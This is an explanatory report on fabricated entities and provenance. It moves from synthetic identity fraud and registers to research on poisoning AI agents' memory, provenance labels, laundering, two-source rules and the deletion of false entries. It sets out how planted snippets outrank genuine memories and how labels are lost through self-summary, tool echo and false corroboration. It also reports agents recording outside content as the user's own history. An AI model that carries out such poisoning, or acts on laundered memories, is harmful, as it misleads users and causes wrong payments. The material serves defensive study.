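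The file can also contain the holder's public key, while the matching secret key stays in the holder's phone or card. To test whether an applicant has the secret key, a lender sends a random number, the phone or card signs it, and the lender checks the signature. Someone who has copied the file but doesn't have the device can't produce that signature. This would prevent much of the fraud that eCBSV misses, since a fraudster who knew a child's details would still need either the child's device or a credential issued in the child's name.

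Experience with signed records suggests that the weak point is likely to move to the systems that issue them. In 2021, EU countries issued Covid certificates as signed QR codes. That October, certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler circulated online, and official checking apps accepted them. Someone had apparently got a genuine issuing system to sign false details, rather than stealing the signing keys. The apps could only confirm that the signature was valid.

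Holders can also lend their credentials. Marketplace brokers sign in with a personal account and a second factor, and CMS forbids them to share it. But GAO describes accounts that ran 600 to 1,000 searches for customers in one day, or submitted more than 800 enrolments, possibly because several people were using the same login. In March 2024, CMS began requiring brokers to sign in again every 12 hours instead of every 30 days, and to pass a check that their details matched. Officials then saw the number of sessions fall sharply. Although these were ordinary logins, people who rent out places on their credit cards might well rent out their phones too.

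No one seems to have published a measurement of how much signed credentials reduce synthetic identity fraud in lending. The effect would depend largely on what lenders accepted instead. In GAO's tests, applicants who used the website had to produce identity documents, but those who used brokers did not. If a bank asks for a signed credential but also accepts a scanned utility bill, fraudsters will use the bill to avoid the stronger check.

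### Registers for companies, drugs, journals and software

None of this helps the agent with Pellworth, which has no Social Security number. Many other kinds of entity have registers, and software can search most of them quickly. A missing entry is suspicious if the register lists nearly every genuine entity, and finding an entry is reassuring if false ones are hard to get, but few registers meet both conditions.

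| Entity | Register | What an entry shows | What a false entry takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | National or state company register | Someone filed the paperwork | A fee and some false details, plus an identity check in some places |
| Medicine | A regulator's list of approved drugs | The regulator reviewed the evidence | Deceiving the regulator throughout a long review |
| Journal | ISSN, the international serial number | A publication uses that title | An application from the publisher |
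| Software package | A public package registry, such as npm or PyPI | Someone uploaded a package under that name | A free account |

Company registers are fairly complete, so if Pellworth claims to be a British limited company and isn't at Companies House, the UK register, the agent should stop there. If Pellworth is listed, that is weaker evidence that it is genuine. In 2013 and 2016, the businessman Kevin Brewer showed how little Companies House checked by registering companies whose directors included a man he had made up and politicians he had listed without their knowledge. In 2018 a court ordered him to pay more than £12,000, in the UK's first successful prosecution for this kind of false filing. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity. This makes it harder to register an invented director, but an attacker can still pay a real person to take the post.

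Pellworth could also quote the registration number of a genuine valve maker. Company registers generally don't list bank accounts, so the agent might confirm that the company exists and then pay someone else. eCBSV has the same gap when all three details are correct. A signed credential for companies could help close this gap. The foundation that oversees Legal Entity Identifiers (20-character codes used mainly in finance) has introduced one, but it would be useful to the agent only if ordinary suppliers had it.

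Even an accurate register of real people doesn't show that they are honest. Every week, CMS compares the licence numbers of Marketplace brokers, of whom there were about 96,000 in January 2026, with a national registry. GAO found that such controls help keep out unlicensed brokers, yet complaints tied to confirmed cases of unauthorised enrolments and plan switches more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. GAO recommends that CMS consider one-time passcodes, which some state marketplaces already use to confirm that a customer has agreed to a change. A passcode would protect real customers from dishonest brokers, but it would do little to stop a fraudster who invents a customer and receives the passcode on their own phone.

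When checking a medicine, an agent has to pick the right list. It is very hard to get a fake drug onto the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of approved drugs. But the FDA also publishes the National Drug Code directory, which is based on what companies submit about their own products and can include drugs the FDA hasn't approved. An agent that looked for a product "in the FDA database" could easily confuse the two.

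Academic registers mostly record that something has been published, whatever its quality. Preprints.org assigns a DOI, the standard identifier for academic papers, to each paper it posts, so the fake papers about bixonimania, the invented eye condition, had DOIs. An ISSN likewise identifies a journal but does not guarantee proper peer review.

Package registries are the easiest to get into. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and anyone who notices a recurring invented name can upload something under it. The security researcher Bar Lanyado reported in 2024 that he had done this with an empty package, which people or their software downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. After his upload, an agent that looked up the name would have found an entry instead of learning that the package was imaginary. Older, well-known packages are safer, but the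 compromised releases of XZ Utils, which came from one of the project's own maintainers, would have passed a check for age and reputation too.

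## Recording where an agent's information came from

If no register can show whether Pellworth Valves exists, the factory's purchasing agent can at least record how it heard of the company. The note it saved didn't say that the information came from an unchecked catalogue.

A provenance label would have recorded where the information came from. Text from the user's keyboard, a web page or an email reaches the software around the model through different channels, so the software can label every memory by channel when the agent saves it, without judging the content.

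For the same reason, the label doesn't show whether the memory is true. If the catalogue lists 200 genuine suppliers alongside Pellworth, the agent's notes on all 201 get the same "untrusted" label. The purchasing manager's messages count as trusted even if she mistypes an account number or repeats something she read on Pellworth's website. The label helps only because false information is more likely to come through some channels than others, and only if the agent uses the label sensibly.

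### Ranking memories by their source

Karunanidhi measured how useful these labels are in Aegis, the open-source memory system he develops. He used LongMemEval, a standard test in which an agent answers questions about past chats and must find the evidence for each answer among about 50 sessions. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote a plausible wrong answer and three snippets of ordinary chat that stated it. The 360 snippets made up about 1.2% of the stored memories.

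Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis's content screening had let all 360 snippets through. Its success against indirect prompt injections came mostly from a stage that looks for passwords and other secrets, which a false statement about playlists doesn't contain.

The false snippets reused key words from the question, so they matched it better than the genuine conversation did. A false snippet came first in the search results for every question. False snippets took up 20% of the 15 results, which means the search found all three nearly every time. Karunanidhi did not try to refine the snippets, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

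Aegis has a second defence, which was also on by default. When the agent searches its memory, the software ranks the results by a score that includes trust:

score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust + other terms

Similarity measures how closely a memory's meaning matches the question, up to a maximum of 1. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for anything from an untrusted channel. A trusted memory therefore starts 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points ahead. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory can make up the difference with a similarity that is 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175 higher. The false snippets' similarity was 0.32 higher, so they easily outranked the trusted memories.

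With this defence on, accuracy was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy without it. Karunanidhi admits that he chose the weight by intuition and could have foreseen the problem with this short calculation.

He then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45. This gave trusted memories a 0.245-point lead, so an untrusted memory needed a similarity advantage of 0.544 to overtake one. Accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But everything labeled untrusted in this test was false, so the label was unrealistically reliable.

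Karunanidhi therefore ran two more tests. In one, he also labelled about 19% of the store as untrusted, all of it harmless conversation, so that about 94% of the untrusted memories were genuine. In the other, he planted no false memories but labelled the conversations that contained the answers as untrusted. The table shows accuracy in each test:

| What the store contained | Trust ignored | Default weight | Stronger weight |
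|---|---|---|---|
| False memories, the only untrusted ones | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories among many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the answers were untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The 70% result overstates how well the defence works, because none of the harmless conversations he had relabelled contained an answer, so pushing them down the ranking also cleared away irrelevant material. In the last test, the search failed to find the needed evidence for any of the 120 questions, and the agent got only five right. It usually admitted that it didn't know, which is better than a confident wrong answer. Still, an attacker could make an agent forget a true fact by getting that fact to arrive through an untrusted channel.

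Most real agents probably fall between these extremes. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be roughly proportional, so an agent that gets 10% of the evidence it needs from untrusted channels would lose about 10% of its answers. A purchasing agent could lose far more, since almost all its information about suppliers comes from outside.

He concludes that no weight in a score of this kind would work well, and suggests limiting how many results can be untrusted. He hasn't built this, and nobody else seems to have published a test of it. The limit would have to be strict, because three of the 15 places were enough to do the damage in his first test. Even if untrusted memories were limited to one place, a false snippet written to match the question would probably take that place from a genuine email.

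### How information loses its label

Karunanidhi's experiments assume that every label is correct, but an attacker may be able to remove a label by laundering. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to do this.

The first is self-summary, in which the agent reads the catalogue and writes a note about Pellworth in its own words. If the software labels notes by who wrote them, this note counts as the agent's own knowledge. The second is tool echo, in which a trusted tool returns something an outsider wrote. For example, the factory's supplier database might include company descriptions that the suppliers submitted. The third is false corroboration, in which the attacker plants several items that agree. If three web pages give the same bank account for Pellworth, a program that counts sources may treat the account as confirmed.

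Agents can launder information without sophisticated help from the attacker. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write helpful notes from material that included outside content, without telling them to keep track of sources. In one set of tests with a small model, 99% of the notes from malicious cases presented the outside content as the user's own history or as an established procedure. In the same tests, 8% of the attacks led to a harmful action, so a developer who counted only harmful actions would have missed how often the notes misstated the source.

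Tool echo can be just as effective. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a memory system that gave less weight to low-trust sources resisted a false claim that came directly from the web. When the same claim arrived through a trusted tool, the attack succeeded every time. The attack failed again when the claim kept its original low-trust label, but tracking labels through real tools is difficult, and the researchers left it to future work. They also found a drawback similar to the one Karunanidhi found. When a true correction came from a low-trust source, average accuracy on questions with conflicting evidence fell from 100% to 54%.

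Some newer designs try to keep the label attached. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a memory system for groups of agents, scores how far to trust a memory based on everything it came from, including earlier memories. It applies separate penalties for untrusted, private and withdrawn material among those sources. A summary of a summary of the Pellworth catalogue would still carry the catalogue's penalty, as long as each step recorded its sources.

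### Tying permission to the original source

Louck's own design controls what a memory can make the agent do. When the agent saves a memory, the software records where it came from. The agent's notes can't have a higher trust level than the material they came from. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs were trusted.

Before a payment or other consequential action, the software follows these steps:

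1. It picks out the detail that matters most for security, such as the account to be paid.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that supplied this detail. If there are none, the action goes ahead.
3. If there are some, it counts the independent trusted sources that support the same detail. Two are enough for the action to go ahead.
4. With fewer than two, it checks whether the user has just approved this exact action. If so, the action goes ahead and the approval expires.
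5. Otherwise, it blocks the action.

If the agent tried to pay Pellworth, the software would trace the bank account to the catalogue, find no trusted source for it and ask the manager to approve the payment. Her approval would cover only that payee and amount, so nobody could switch the account afterwards.

Louck supports the design with three theorems about a simplified model of an agent's memory. The first is that laundering can beat a defence that relies on a memory's wording, or on a record of its ancestry that rewriting can break. The second is that a safe defence must record a memory's origin when the agent saves it. The third is that recording the origin and following the rule above is enough to prevent any untrusted memory from triggering an action without the required support.

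A program checked these results in every possible state of the model, which has three memory slots and at most two sessions. The third theorem held in all 3,270 reachable states. Louck also argues that it holds for any number of slots and sessions, because no possible step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The program checked this for the small model, but extending it to larger models rests partly on an argument by hand.

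The theorem about wording is the easiest to accept without a computer, since content filters have the same weakness. For summaries made within a single session, *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) gives a related limit on how well software can tell laundered records from legitimate ones by their text.

For a practical test, Louck ran five kinds of defence on eight language models. The tasks included payments, purchases, changes of settings and sending data. This table shows how often the attacker's action went through:

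| Defence | Attack without laundering | Attack with laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking ancestry | 0% | 47% |
| Controlling data within a session, but trusting memory | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% |

Louck's design also allowed every legitimate action backed by two trusted sources. In a related test, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77% without the two-source route.

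The perfect score mainly confirms that the software follows its rule. The benchmark gave it the correct origin of every memory, and the rule forbids exactly the kind of action that counted as a successful attack. Louck also wrote simplified versions of the rival defences, one of which trusts everything in memory by design. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that its failure doesn't show that every system of that type would fail.

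Two of Louck's other tests are closer to real use. With Mem0, a memory system that companies already use, attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without the defence and in none with it. He also reproduced four published attacks, including MemoryGraft's false success stories. These attacks succeeded 38% of the time against undefended agents, but none of 1,152 attempts succeeded against his design.

All of this depends on labelling information correctly when it enters the system. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, the software will label the attacker's messages as trusted. Xu and colleagues tested how false records affected a similar defence of their own. It blocked every attack when its records were intact. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded, and when they understated the risk of 10% of risky actions, about 11% succeeded.

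### Advice the rule doesn't cover

Louck deliberately leaves biased answers out of scope. His software can show where an untrusted memory came from, but it doesn't stop the memory from influencing what the agent tells the user.

For an invented supplier, that may be all the attacker needs. The agent recommends Pellworth, the manager replies "fine, order five", and her reply counts as fresh approval from a trusted user. The rule has worked as intended, but the claim about Pellworth now has the manager's authority behind it. She was relying on the agent's advice, and nobody else has checked the supplier.

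PerMIT, the design by Jiang and colleagues, goes further by hiding untrusted memories from the main agent. A second model, which can't use tools, searches them and passes the agent a placeholder instead of the text. The software then shows the exact text and its source to the user or to a separate checker model. The main agent can read the text only after one of them approves it.

Jiang and colleagues proved that untrusted memory can influence the agent only through what appears at this checkpoint. A computer has checked the core of the proof for a single user and sessions of any length. In their tests, no attacks succeeded when a language model acted as the checker. But they state that trust in their system means permission, not factual correctness, so the agent can use a false delivery time if the manager approves it.

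A purchasing agent would also struggle to work with placeholders. To compare five suppliers, it has to read their prices and delivery times, so somebody has to approve those details first, and the manager might end up doing most of the comparison herself.

### What it costs to enforce labels

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent replication of Louck's work. Motwani wrote a new version of the main rules and tested it on six current models. Each model acted as an office assistant for 60 sessions, handling details such as suppliers' bank accounts. Across five runs, Motwani planted 150 false or malicious items per model in outside documents. The new version relied on the user's approval and had no two-source route, so the study doesn't test that part of Louck's design.

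Motwani also tried showing the labels to the model without enforcing them. The table shows how many of the planted items later caused a wrong action:

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
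| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

For four of the models, showing the label was nearly enough on its own, but it had little effect on Llama. Xu and colleagues had also found that notes about sources in the text of a memory didn't reliably stop small models from acting on that memory. A developer who relies on labels to change the model's behavior would have to retest them whenever the model changed.

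When a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The labels failed when there was no trusted entry to choose. Without any defence, planted details succeeded on the five more vulnerable models 20% to 82% of the time when they contradicted the user, and 44% to 100% of the time when the user had never supplied the detail. This matters for an invented entity like Pellworth, because the user supplied none of what the agent knows about it.

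Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user. That share fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%, because the 105 requests depended on 15 genuine facts from outside. The user had to supply or confirm each fact once, which affected 14% of requests. After that, the agent could treat the fact as the user's own statement.

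How often an agent has to ask its user for approval therefore depends on how many different outside facts it needs, not how often it uses them. An agent that pays the same 20 suppliers every month would soon stop asking, but one that looks for new suppliers would keep asking, and its user might start approving requests without reading them. In the main test, Motwani's simulated user approved one bad request in ten, which let 5% of the attacks on Llama through. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, 15% of the attacks got through.

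Labels can also spread to the wrong memories. When Motwani showed the labels without enforcing them, the software sometimes merged the user's own statement with an untrusted entry on the same subject and, to be safe, gave the result the lower trust label. Careful models then asked the user for information the user had already given. With Gemini, 80 of 155 questions to the user were repeats. Keeping trusted and untrusted memories separate solved this.

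These tests used simple attacks and a simulated user who always knew the right answer. A real manager asked to confirm Pellworth's bank account may look it up in the same catalogue the agent took it from.

### When two trusted sources have one owner

The New Jersey fraud ring, whose sham companies reported to credit bureaus, could probably have beaten Louck's two-source rule. If a lender had required two trusted sources to confirm that a borrower had repaid a debt, two of these companies could have confirmed it. This doesn't contradict Louck's theorem, because the theorem assumes that an attacker can't create trusted sources, and the ring could.

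Louck does define independence strictly, requiring two sources to have separate cryptographic identities, separate management and no shared source of data. The sham companies could easily have met the first condition and appeared to meet the others, because nothing in their reports showed who owned them. Asking two credit bureaus would not have helped if the same sham company reported to both. The bureaus are separate businesses, so only the third condition would have ruled them out as independent sources, and only if the lender knew where their data came from.

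Louck tested the rule on three models by letting the attacker take over some of the trusted sources. Taking over one source was not enough to get a false detail accepted. With two unrelated sources, the attack succeeded 67% of the time, and the rate was the same for two sources with the same owner if the software counted them separately. If the software had information about the common owner, it counted the two as one source and the attack always failed.

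Requiring three sources stopped an attacker who controlled two. But the New Jersey ring had dozens of companies, so raising the threshold would not have stopped it for long. A higher threshold helps only if each additional source is hard for the attacker to get.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any given trusted source. If two sources are independent, the chance that the attacker controls both is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. If they have the same owner, the chance is still 1%, and the second source adds no protection.

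Many sources are only partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for how much they are worth. If k sources make errors of similar size, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, then

equivalent number of independent sources = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of sources is worth more than two. If the sources are exact copies, the correlation is 1 and together they are worth one. The formula assumes ordinary measurement errors that follow a normal distribution, so it can't quantify a fraud. But it shows why a long list of similar sources can be weak evidence even when all of them are honest.

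### Who decides which sources count

In Louck's design, whoever sets up the agent must list the trusted sources and record which ones are connected. The factory might have its agent set up by a software company that has never heard of its suppliers. Credit bureaus had far more experience of their own industry and still accepted the sham companies' data.

Leaving the decision to the model is risky. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models news reports from invented outlets that made false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report.

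The researchers then added a note explaining that all three reports were reprints of one story. The share of claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fell from 76% to zero, but the two small models hardly changed. Current models may do better than these older ones, but someone still had to know that the reports were reprints to write the note. A program that compared the wording of articles linked 92% of lightly edited copies to their originals, but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten.

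Knowing where evidence came from is more useful than knowing how many outlets repeated it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model to trace each source to its "evidence root", such as an interview, an experiment or a dataset. Two articles based on the same press release share one root, as do the dermatologists' article and the hoax paper on bixonimania that it cited.

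*AutoVerifier* (2026) instead looks for signs of a connection between sources, such as shared authors or institutions and citations of each other. This could also have linked the two bixonimania papers, because one cited the other. It would be less useful against someone who gives every fake source a different author and institution and leaves out citations between them. The New Jersey ring, for example, had no reason to make its companies mention each other.

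Another approach is to grade sources by their record. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows a method that Muslim scholars developed to judge sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. They recorded everyone who had passed a saying on, graded each person's reliability, and trusted the chain no more than its weakest member. A second, independent chain could raise the grade. Raja applied the method to 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with programs in place of people. It recovered the correct grades for three of four sources but missed the one with the most errors, because that source appeared too rarely in the data used for grading. A newly formed sham company would also have too little record to grade. Raja excludes collusion between sources, which Metales and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

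Checking a claim with several AI agents may not add much independent evidence either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model, documents or tools can provide much less information than three independent sources would. If all three search the web for Pellworth, they may find the same planted page.

Even an accurate record of sources helps only if someone checks it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) notes that an agent with many stored beliefs has time to follow only a few links back to the evidence before it acts, so it may skip the one that matters. Louck's software avoids this by checking the origin of the crucial detail every time, but it still relies on someone else's list of trusted sources.

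Digital signatures can show who vouched for a file. The best-known standard for photos, videos and other media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under this standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file. A valid signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed the record and that the signed content hasn't changed since, but not that the content is true. Pellworth's inventor could hang a sign on a rented warehouse, photograph it with a camera that supports the standard and get a valid signed record for the picture. A missing record isn't strong evidence of fraud either, because many cameras don't create one and many websites remove it. The software that checks these signatures also needs a list of acceptable signers, and someone has to decide who belongs on it.

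## Removing a fabricated entity once it is found

Provenance records can help show that an entity is false, but someone still has to remove it. Banks often don't remove fabricated borrowers because they never realise that the borrowers were invented. Deleting a false entry from an AI agent's memory may leave several copies behind.

### Frauds recorded as bad debts

Banks often record a bust-out by someone like Sam, the imaginary copywriter, as an ordinary bad debt. The Federal Reserve attributes such mistakes partly to the lack of a common definition of synthetic identity fraud. Each bank classifies losses under its own policy. A bank that sells Sam's debt to a collection agency for part of its value also has little reason to investigate his identity.

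Investigating Sam may cost more than the bank can recover from him, but it can also expose other frauds. Suppose an investigation costs $2,000 and recovers nothing from him, but uncovers nine other invented customers with the same phone number. If each would have taken $15,000, the bank saves $135,000. But if the nine have accounts at other banks, the bank pays for an investigation that benefits its competitors.

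Missed payments drop off a credit report after seven years, so that people who once fell behind get a fresh start. Sam gets one too. His Social Security number belongs to a child who was five when the fraudster began using it. If Sam busts out two years later, his missed payments disappear when the child is 14, which leaves time for a second two-year scheme before the child is old enough to apply for a loan.

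### Disputes that erase true records

A fraudster may be able to get unpaid debts off a credit report in less than seven years. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry and must delete anything it can't verify. The Federal Reserve describes fraudsters who flood a bank with claims so that it can't investigate them all before the deadline. The deleted entries may well be accurate, since somebody did borrow money in Sam's name and fail to repay it, but Sam's fabricated identity stays on file.

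When a fraudster gets charges reversed by claiming identity theft, the bank may also reopen the credit line. Many banks automatically settle claims below a certain amount, to save on investigations and avoid annoying honest customers. A fraudster who works out that the limit is $100 can dispute 50 charges of $99 and get $4,950 back without an investigation. In 2017, a Federal Trade Commission rule change let people claim identity theft without a police report. Experts suggested to the Federal Reserve that this had contributed to a rise in disputes, but its 2019 paper includes no figures.

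The change presumably also helped real victims. Since Sam used the number first, the child it belongs to has to prove who they are and then get his accounts off their credit report. The Federal Reserve notes that some victims learn of the problem only at 18, when they apply for a first car loan or student loan. They generally don't owe the fraudster's debts if they can prove they weren't behind the false identity, but they may have to pay legal fees. A lack of time to check disputes can let a fraudster's succeed, but it hurts the real holder, whose dispute succeeds only if somebody checks it.

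### What is left after deleting a false note

Suppose that on April 20 the factory's purchasing manager learns that Pellworth Valves doesn't exist. The agent saved its first note about the company on March 3. Since then:

- The agent has used that note in a comparison of five valve suppliers.
- It has used the comparison in an emergency plan that makes Pellworth the first choice.
- A second agent, which handles the accounts, has read the plan and saved a note that Pellworth is an approved supplier.
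- The factory has paid Pellworth a $2,000 deposit.

Deleting the first note does not delete the copies made from it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how often such copies survive. They inserted 71 secrets, such as door codes, into long conversations and had a language model summarize each session and extract facts from it. After they deleted the original messages, 60 of the secrets were still readable in exact form in the model's notes. Someone who stole all the files could recover 70 in some form, partly because deleted text remains in unused parts of a database. For a false supplier, the figure of 60 is more relevant, because an agent reads its notes but not leftover database pages.

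Such leftovers affect answers. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a supply-chain assistant stored facts about made-up entities and drew conclusions from them. When the researchers corrected a wrong fact but left the outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of related questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Having the corrected fact in memory probably limited the damage, but deleting the note about Pellworth leaves no correction to contradict the copies.

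The manager could ask the agent to clean up its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system. When planted content had got into memory, the agents removed it 86.3% of the time. Only 56.1% of the time did they also keep all the genuine memories they were supposed to keep. Results depended heavily on the software. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, the agent OpenClaw cleaned up properly in 93% of cases and the agent Hermes in 24%.

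### Following the lineage

A lineage record lists what each note came from, so software can start at a false entry and find everything that depends on it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the type of source, the time, which agent wrote the note, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed it and any later changes.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses such records to block sensitive actions that rely on untrusted sources. It signs every entry and links it to the entries the model was reading at the time. As in Louck's design, notes based on an untrusted source inherit its label. Deleting an entry adds a signed marker and keeps the original, so an attacker can't quietly erase the evidence. In six banking tests with a deliberately vulnerable setup, attacks always succeeded without lineage tracking and never succeeded with it.

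To decide which links count, MemLineage can score each one by how much the earlier entry influenced the later one, and pass the label on only when the score is above a threshold. If the score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further rewriting, it is 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth rewriting would lose the label, and MemLineage treats a note with no strong links as trusted.

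It is safer to count everything the model was reading when it wrote a note as a source of that note. Ameur and colleagues' system does this and encrypts each note with a key computed from the keys of its sources. Destroying one source's key makes every note derived from it unreadable, even in backups. A thief could recover none of the 71 secrets. When the researchers linked each note only to the three most similar sources, the topics of 13 secrets leaked.

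The drawback is that many harmless notes disappear too. If a note draws on f messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the note survives only if none of its own messages is among them:

chance of surviving ≈ (1 − p)^f

When 1% of messages are deleted, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 180 has a 16% chance. In the experiments, deleting 1% erased 73% of notes when the model summarised whole sessions and could see earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The model could rewrite the lost notes from what remained. In the whole-session setup, a score for answer quality fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the notes.

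Deleting every descendant may be excessive if the aim is correct answers rather than secrecy. Chae and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a wrong fact needed repair. For example, a note that the factory can get a valve within a week is still true if another supplier delivers that fast. A language model that recorded only the links it thought mattered covered about half of the descendants in the longest chains but still reached at least 95% of the outdated conclusions. This standard works less well for an invented supplier, because a comparison that correctly ranks another company first may need no repair yet still list Pellworth as real.

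Missing links are a bigger problem. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) withdraw everything derived from a bad source, then restore only the items they can rebuild and check. With complete records, this method leaves no affected items in use. When they removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, because one missing link can hide everything after it in the chain. That is still far less than the 70% to 94% left in use by the six existing memory systems they tested.

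They could also restore fewer of the candidates for repair after a deletion than after a correction. The share restored was 22% versus 45% in tool-use tasks, and 5% versus 33% in tasks that relied on long-term memory. There is no correct version of Pellworth to substitute, so removing it is a deletion.

Lineage is even harder to trace across several agents. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most work on provenance produces static logs rather than records that software can use for deletion. Methods that do follow lineage assume it has no loops, but agents that delegate to each other can create them. The accounts agent approved Pellworth because of the purchasing agent's plan, and the purchasing agent might later cite that approval in a new plan.

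### Rolling memory back

Another option is to restore the memory as it was before the false entry. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete copy of the memory every time the agent writes to it. When a user asks in ordinary language to undo something, the software finds a matching version and discards all later ones. This works better than telling the model to ignore what it has learned since. On one set of long conversations, three models scored between 13.5% and 20.6% for answer quality when they saw the whole history and were told to ignore the later part, and between 31.3% and 38.5% after a rollback.

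Finding the right version is difficult. According to the paper's tables, the software picked exactly the right one for 20.5% of requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on another, though the paper's text gives 39.4% for the second. A version that is too recent still contains the false entry. A lineage record with the date of that entry would make the search unnecessary.

Rolling back memory also discards every genuine note written after the restore point. If the purchasing agent saves ten useful notes per working day, rolling back from April 20 to March 2 loses about 350. If Pellworth had been in memory for two years, rolling back would lose about 5,000. An attacker therefore benefits from planting an entry early, even if the agent doesn't trust old notes more, because the victim will be more reluctant to roll back.

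Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared less drastic repairs with a complete reset. In each of 150 cases, a faulty memory had led an agent to a wrong answer, and the researchers told every repair method which memory was at fault. They counted a case as failing again if the agent, after giving a correct answer, got the same request wrong when they repeated it with the repaired memory:

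| Repair | Correct answer after repair | Failed again | Genuine memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 41% | 20% | 0% |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34% | 43% | 79% |
| Let a language model judge what to repair | 77% | 12% | 100% |
| Follow lineage and redo only the affected steps needed for the answer | 85% | 27% | 100% |
| Follow lineage and redo every step possible | 84% | 7% | 100% |

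Redoing every step took about 24 calls to the model per case, compared with fewer than six for the selective version.

The lineage method keeps a derived note if it is supported by at least one source that nobody has identified as faulty. In these tests, 141 of 143 derived notes passed that check, so the results show little about how well the method cleans up derived notes. The rule would also help an attacker who had planted a second catalogue listing Pellworth, because the second catalogue, while undiscovered, would protect notes derived from the first.

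For Pellworth, the repairs would work out as follows:

| Repair | First note | Three derived notes | Genuine notes since March 3 | $2,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the first note | Removed | All remain | Kept | Not recovered |
| Roll back the purchasing agent | Removed | The accounts agent's note remains | Lost | Not recovered |
| Follow complete lineage across both agents | Removed | All removed, and the agent rebuilds the comparison with four suppliers | Kept, though the agent may have to rewrite some | Not recovered, but traced to the first note |
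| Follow lineage with the link from comparison to plan missing | Removed | The plan and the accounts agent's note remain | Kept, though the agent may have to rewrite some | Neither recovered nor traced |

Changing the agent's memory does not recover the deposit. Su and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both say their systems cannot undo outside effects like this one. The manager has to contact the bank, and a lineage record helps mainly by showing her which other payments to question.

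### Removing false information from a trained model

If the model itself learned about Pellworth in training, there is no note to delete. Each training document slightly changes a huge number of weights, which also store everything else the model learned, and no lineage record connects a weight to a web page. Cureus's retraction of the article that cited bixonimania could not alter models already trained on it.

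Developers could retrain the model without the false documents, but they would have to find them all and pay for another training run. Machine unlearning approximates this at lower cost. The developer supplies examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then adjusts the existing weights to suppress what it should forget with as little damage as possible to the rest.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods on a small set of added weights that helped a language model use software tools. Before any repair, the model suppressed 8.7% of what it was supposed to forget. Full retraining raised this to 91.8% and kept 96.2% of the model's useful performance. LUNE, a method from 2025, suppressed 86.4% and kept 93.4% of useful performance in about an eighth of the computing time. BLUR, from 2026, suppressed slightly more, at 88.2%, but took 3.7 times as long as LUNE.

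These conditions were favourable because the researchers had records showing which examples to forget. A developer trying to remove Pellworth from a model trained on the open web would have to find every page that mentioned it. Suppression is also weaker than erasure, and Zhao and colleagues caution that their results do not prove the information is gone.

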